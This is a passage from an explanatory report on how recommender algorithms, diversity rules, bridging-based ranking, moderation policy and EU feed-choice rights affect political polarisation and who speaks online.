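A platform with low regret can still lose engagement because of the rule, since regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the rule. In the example with two equal and opposed groups, a quarter of recommendations go to people who never respond to them, so the platform loses 25% of its engagement however well it learns.

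The loss is much smaller when people are less divided. In the earlier example, each user speaks 60% of the time in one community and 40% in the other, and UCB1 gives the less favoured community 130 of the first 1,000 recommendations. A minimum of 25% would raise that to about 250 and reduce the number of comments by 24 out of 574, or 4%. If half the users prefer each community, the segregation index for recommendations would fall from 0.55 to 0.25. The minimum would change little over the first 100 recommendations, because UCB1 already gives the less favoured community 30% of them while it explores.

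Borgs and colleagues tested their rule on the film ratings of 58 people, treating genres as categories, and described the loss of utility as minor. The loss was larger for fans of romances and thrillers, whose tastes differ, than for fans of horror films and thrillers. But film ratings probably understate the loss for politics. Someone who rates thrillers 4 out of 5 and romances 3.5 loses only 3% of their enjoyment if a quarter of their films are romances. People also tend to rate only films they chose to watch, so the romances they would have hated are missing from the data.

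A regulator could replace the rule's minimum with a penalty for falling short of it. The auditor would need only a record of what each user saw, not access to the algorithm. If the penalty is too low, the platform earns more by paying it and continuing to personalise.

### Whether opposing views backfire

In the opinion model of De Pasquale and colleagues, a 75–25 mix would leave two users half the opinion scale apart instead of at opposite ends. Making half of all recommendations random would have the same effect. But the model assumes that people's opinions move towards what they read. Sarkar and Hadfield cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, as evidence that opinions can move away from it.

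Later experiments make a general backfire effect look unlikely. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes a field experiment by Levy (2021), who asked people to subscribe to news organisations they disagreed with. Affective polarisation fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. In the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, people saw more posts from opposing sources, and their attitudes did not measurably change in either direction.

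The Facebook figures also suggest that γ = 0.5 is a mild requirement. In the control group, 53.7% of posts came from a user's own side and 20.7% from the other. If those figures were the same for liberals and conservatives and the two groups were equal in size, each side would supply about 37% of all posts, and the rule would require everyone to see at least 19% from each. The average user's feed already met that requirement, so only people with more one-sided feeds would notice a difference.

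A more serious objection is that the rule depends on which side a post comes from, not on its tone. An engagement-driven platform could fill the required 25% with opponents' most provocative posts, which would give people more contact with the other side and a worse impression of it. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their rule protects content from a hate group as it does content from any other minority.

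### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. A simple version would score each post by its approval rate on the side that likes it less. In an invented example, 40% of liberals and 2% of conservatives approve of post A, while 15% of liberals and 14% of conservatives approve of post B. Ranking by average approval would put A first, 21% to 14.5%, but the bridging score would put B first, 14% to 2%.

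X already uses this principle in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. A note becomes public if contributors with differing viewpoints agree that it is accurate, as The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using community notes to identify popular posts* explains. In June 2025, X began asking a few contributors in the United States to rate ordinary posts that had received some early likes. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X planned to use these ratings to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. The pilot was designed to collect ratings, so it does not show how a feed ranked by such an algorithm would affect readers.

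*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* provides the best evidence on bridging, although that evidence is mixed. Of the five designs it tested, Diverse Approval is the closest to the definition of bridging. It replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable, interesting and engaging. This did not significantly reduce affective polarisation, but the design relied on predicted approval, and the posts that both sides actually approve of might be different.

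Two other designs used software to rate the language of posts. Moving compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up the feed had no significant effect by itself. When the researchers also moved insults, moral outrage and similar material down, affective polarisation fell by 0.042 s.d. The difference between these two designs was not significant, so the experiment can't establish that moving hostile posts down made the difference. But the result fits what Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down the feed.

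Across all five designs, affective polarisation fell by about as much as it rises in two and a half years of its long-term trend in the United States. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. Their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, while empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly. The polarisation result was significant only at the usual 5% level, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so another large trial would be valuable.

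The drawbacks for platforms were small. Participants with the altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit than people with the normal feeds, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from the design that added news and from one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. The design that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones did not significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five for a platform to adopt.

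Bridging might also hide complaints that deserve attention. If members of a small religious group post about discrimination by the majority, few people in the majority may approve of the post, even if it is accurate. A ranking that required approval from both groups would then hide it. The designs that rate a post's language partly avoid this problem because a well-reasoned post can score well even if it is unpopular.

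These results concern attitudes and time spent on the platforms, so they don't show whether bridging brings silent moderates into the discussion. Sarkar and Hadfield's model suggests what might happen if UCB1 received a reward only when a user's post won approval from both sides. An ideological community has no members from the other side, so recommending one would never earn a reward. UCB1 would learn to recommend the mixed community to anyone whose posts had some appeal to opponents. Recommending either community to an extremist whose posts pleased only allies would earn nothing, so UCB1 would keep dividing that person's recommendations evenly between the two.

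### Why stricter moderation can silence moderates

In Sarkar and Hadfield's model, stricter moderation of harsh speech silences moderates first, even if it is meant to encourage them. It raises α, the cost of speaking, for everyone, and moderates have less to gain from speaking.

The earlier example of ten people shows how this can escalate. With α at 0.7 and correct beliefs about others, only the people at 0.45 and 0.55 are silent, and the gap between the two sides' speakers is 0.55. If α rises to 0.8 and the other values stay the same, the people at 0.40 and 0.60 also fall silent, and the gap widens to 0.67. The people at 0.05 and 0.95 still speak at full intensity. If everyone then assumes that what they hear reflects what others believe, the people at 0.35 and 0.65 will expect a harsher discussion and drop out too. Only the four most extreme people will still speak, and the gap will be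 0.85.

However, results from the 2024 version of the model suggested the opposite, and the assumption that moderation makes all speech more burdensome is questionable. A moderator who removes threats places little burden on someone who politely supports an exception for life-saving drugs.

Sarkar and Hadfield propose treating moderates' rhetoric more leniently than extremists'. For example, someone who opposes animal testing in every context would face tighter restrictions than someone who accepts it in some contexts. They acknowledge that political communities may find this unacceptable, and there are strong reasons to object. Two people could use the same insult and receive different penalties because of their opinions. The policy would also favour whichever opinions were in the middle at the time. Many reforms began as extreme positions, and this policy would have made it harder to argue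 for them.

It would also be difficult to apply, because a platform would have to infer each person's opinion from what they write, and extremists would have a reason to disguise theirs.

The only alternative Sarkar and Hadfield see is to regulate everyone's rhetoric aggressively, much as legislatures do with civility rules and newspapers do with editorial standards. This need not conflict with their finding about uniform costs, because a ceiling on rhetoric works differently from a cost. Suppose α stays at 0.7 and the platform removes anything with an intensity above 0.4. Nobody has to expect more than 0.4 from anyone else, and in the model even the people at 0.45 and 0.55 do best to speak, with an intensity of about 0.37. All ten people therefore speak, and the gap they hear is the true one, 0.46.

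This calculation assumes that moderators enforce the ceiling reliably and that people believe they will. The civility reminders that Oswald and colleagues tried on Reddit carried no penalties, so a fair test would need forums that enforce the ceiling and a record of who reads without posting.

### Promoting participatory organisations

Sarkar and Hadfield also propose showing people with extreme opinions more material from participatory organisations, which portray both sides as moderate. In the model, extremists speak after hearing from either kind of organisation, so UCB1 gets the same reward from both, and the platform could choose the participatory organisation every time without losing any comments. The extremists' opinions would stay the same, but they would see their opponents as more moderate.

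That view might be too mild, since members of the participatory community already underestimated the gap between the two sides. The platform would also have to decide which real organisations count as participatory. An advocacy group that lost its audience as a result could reasonably call the decision politically biased.

Promoting sources for their reliability is easier to defend than promoting them for their effect on people's beliefs. One design in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* added articles from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics, matched to each user's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect of the five designs. Users did not become better informed about the news, so the reduction probably did not come from learning more facts. The design also worsened their experience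 of the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations.

### A legal right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of very large platforms, those used by at least 10% of the EU's population each month, a way to avoid personalised recommendations. Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Because the rule covers each recommender system, it should apply to suggested groups as well as the main feed.

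A feed without profiling could show a country's most popular posts instead of ordering posts by time, and it could still favour provocative material. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network divided by party even without personalisation.

The European Commission enforces these duties. In August 2026, it added Reddit to the list of very large platforms, which extends the right to a site built around communities (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram break the Act through features that encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. That case concerns compulsive use, not political sorting, but a remedy that weakened the incentive to maximise engagement could affect both.

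In 2025, the Dutch digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that people should be able to decide which timeline they see. Its own account, *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), reports that the organisation won twice and then spent months using Meta's platforms to check whether the company was obeying the court's orders. This kind of checking matters because a right to choose has little value if a platform makes the choice hard to find or keeps resetting it.

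Platforms may soon have a stronger reason to give users control. EU law protects services that host other people's posts from liability for those posts, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2026 that a service can lose this protection if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Singular*). In September, a Frankfurt court held Meta liable for fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram because its algorithms disqualified it from this protection (Stan, 2026, *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

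A German court has also named Bluesky and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, as examples of services that could keep the protection. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, Hof (2026) argues that the court misunderstood how Bluesky's feeds work but that its reasoning about user control could still help open networks. If other courts agree, a platform could reduce its legal risk by letting users choose how the posts they see are ranked. However, the ruling was about fraudulent advertisements and may not apply to political posts.

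### How many people choose their own feed

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans say they prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

Fewer people seem to act on this preference. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, only 24% of the X users were using the chronological feed when the study began, although they could switch feeds at any time. The two samples are not comparable, and neither covers Europeans using the option that the Digital Services Act guarantees. But people often keep default settings, so probably only a minority will use a right that requires them to change one.

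The heavy users' preference for engagement ranking is a particular problem if they also write most of the posts. They would keep seeing and responding to engagement-ranked material, and everyone else would read the resulting posts, even in a chronological feed.

Bluesky users can choose from more than two feeds, because anyone can build a feed for others to use. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, which predicts how engaging and how constructive each post is and lets users weight the two with sliders. Users can also choose where the posts come from, such as accounts they follow or popular posts elsewhere on Bluesky. Reasoning, curiosity and respect raise a post's constructiveness score, while scapegoating and outrage lower its rank. The score builds on the same Google classifiers as the constructive-post designs in *The Prosocial Ranking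 Challenge*.

More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026, a respectable number for a new feed but a small fraction of Bluesky's tens of millions of registered accounts. People who seek out a constructive feed may also need it less than most other users do.

Other custom feeds have nothing to do with politics. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. By September 2025, its users had given 161,669 likes to posts that had appeared in the feed. Only 8,637 of those likes came within a minute of opening the feed, so users may have seen many of the posts they liked elsewhere. Posts near the top received far more likes and reposts than those lower down. Users who choose a feed are therefore still influenced by its ranking, although they can switch to another if they dislike the results.

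User control could even increase sorting, as the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences suggests. Someone with full control over their feed might remove their political opponents altogether, choosing a more one-sided feed than an engagement-driven recommender would have given them.
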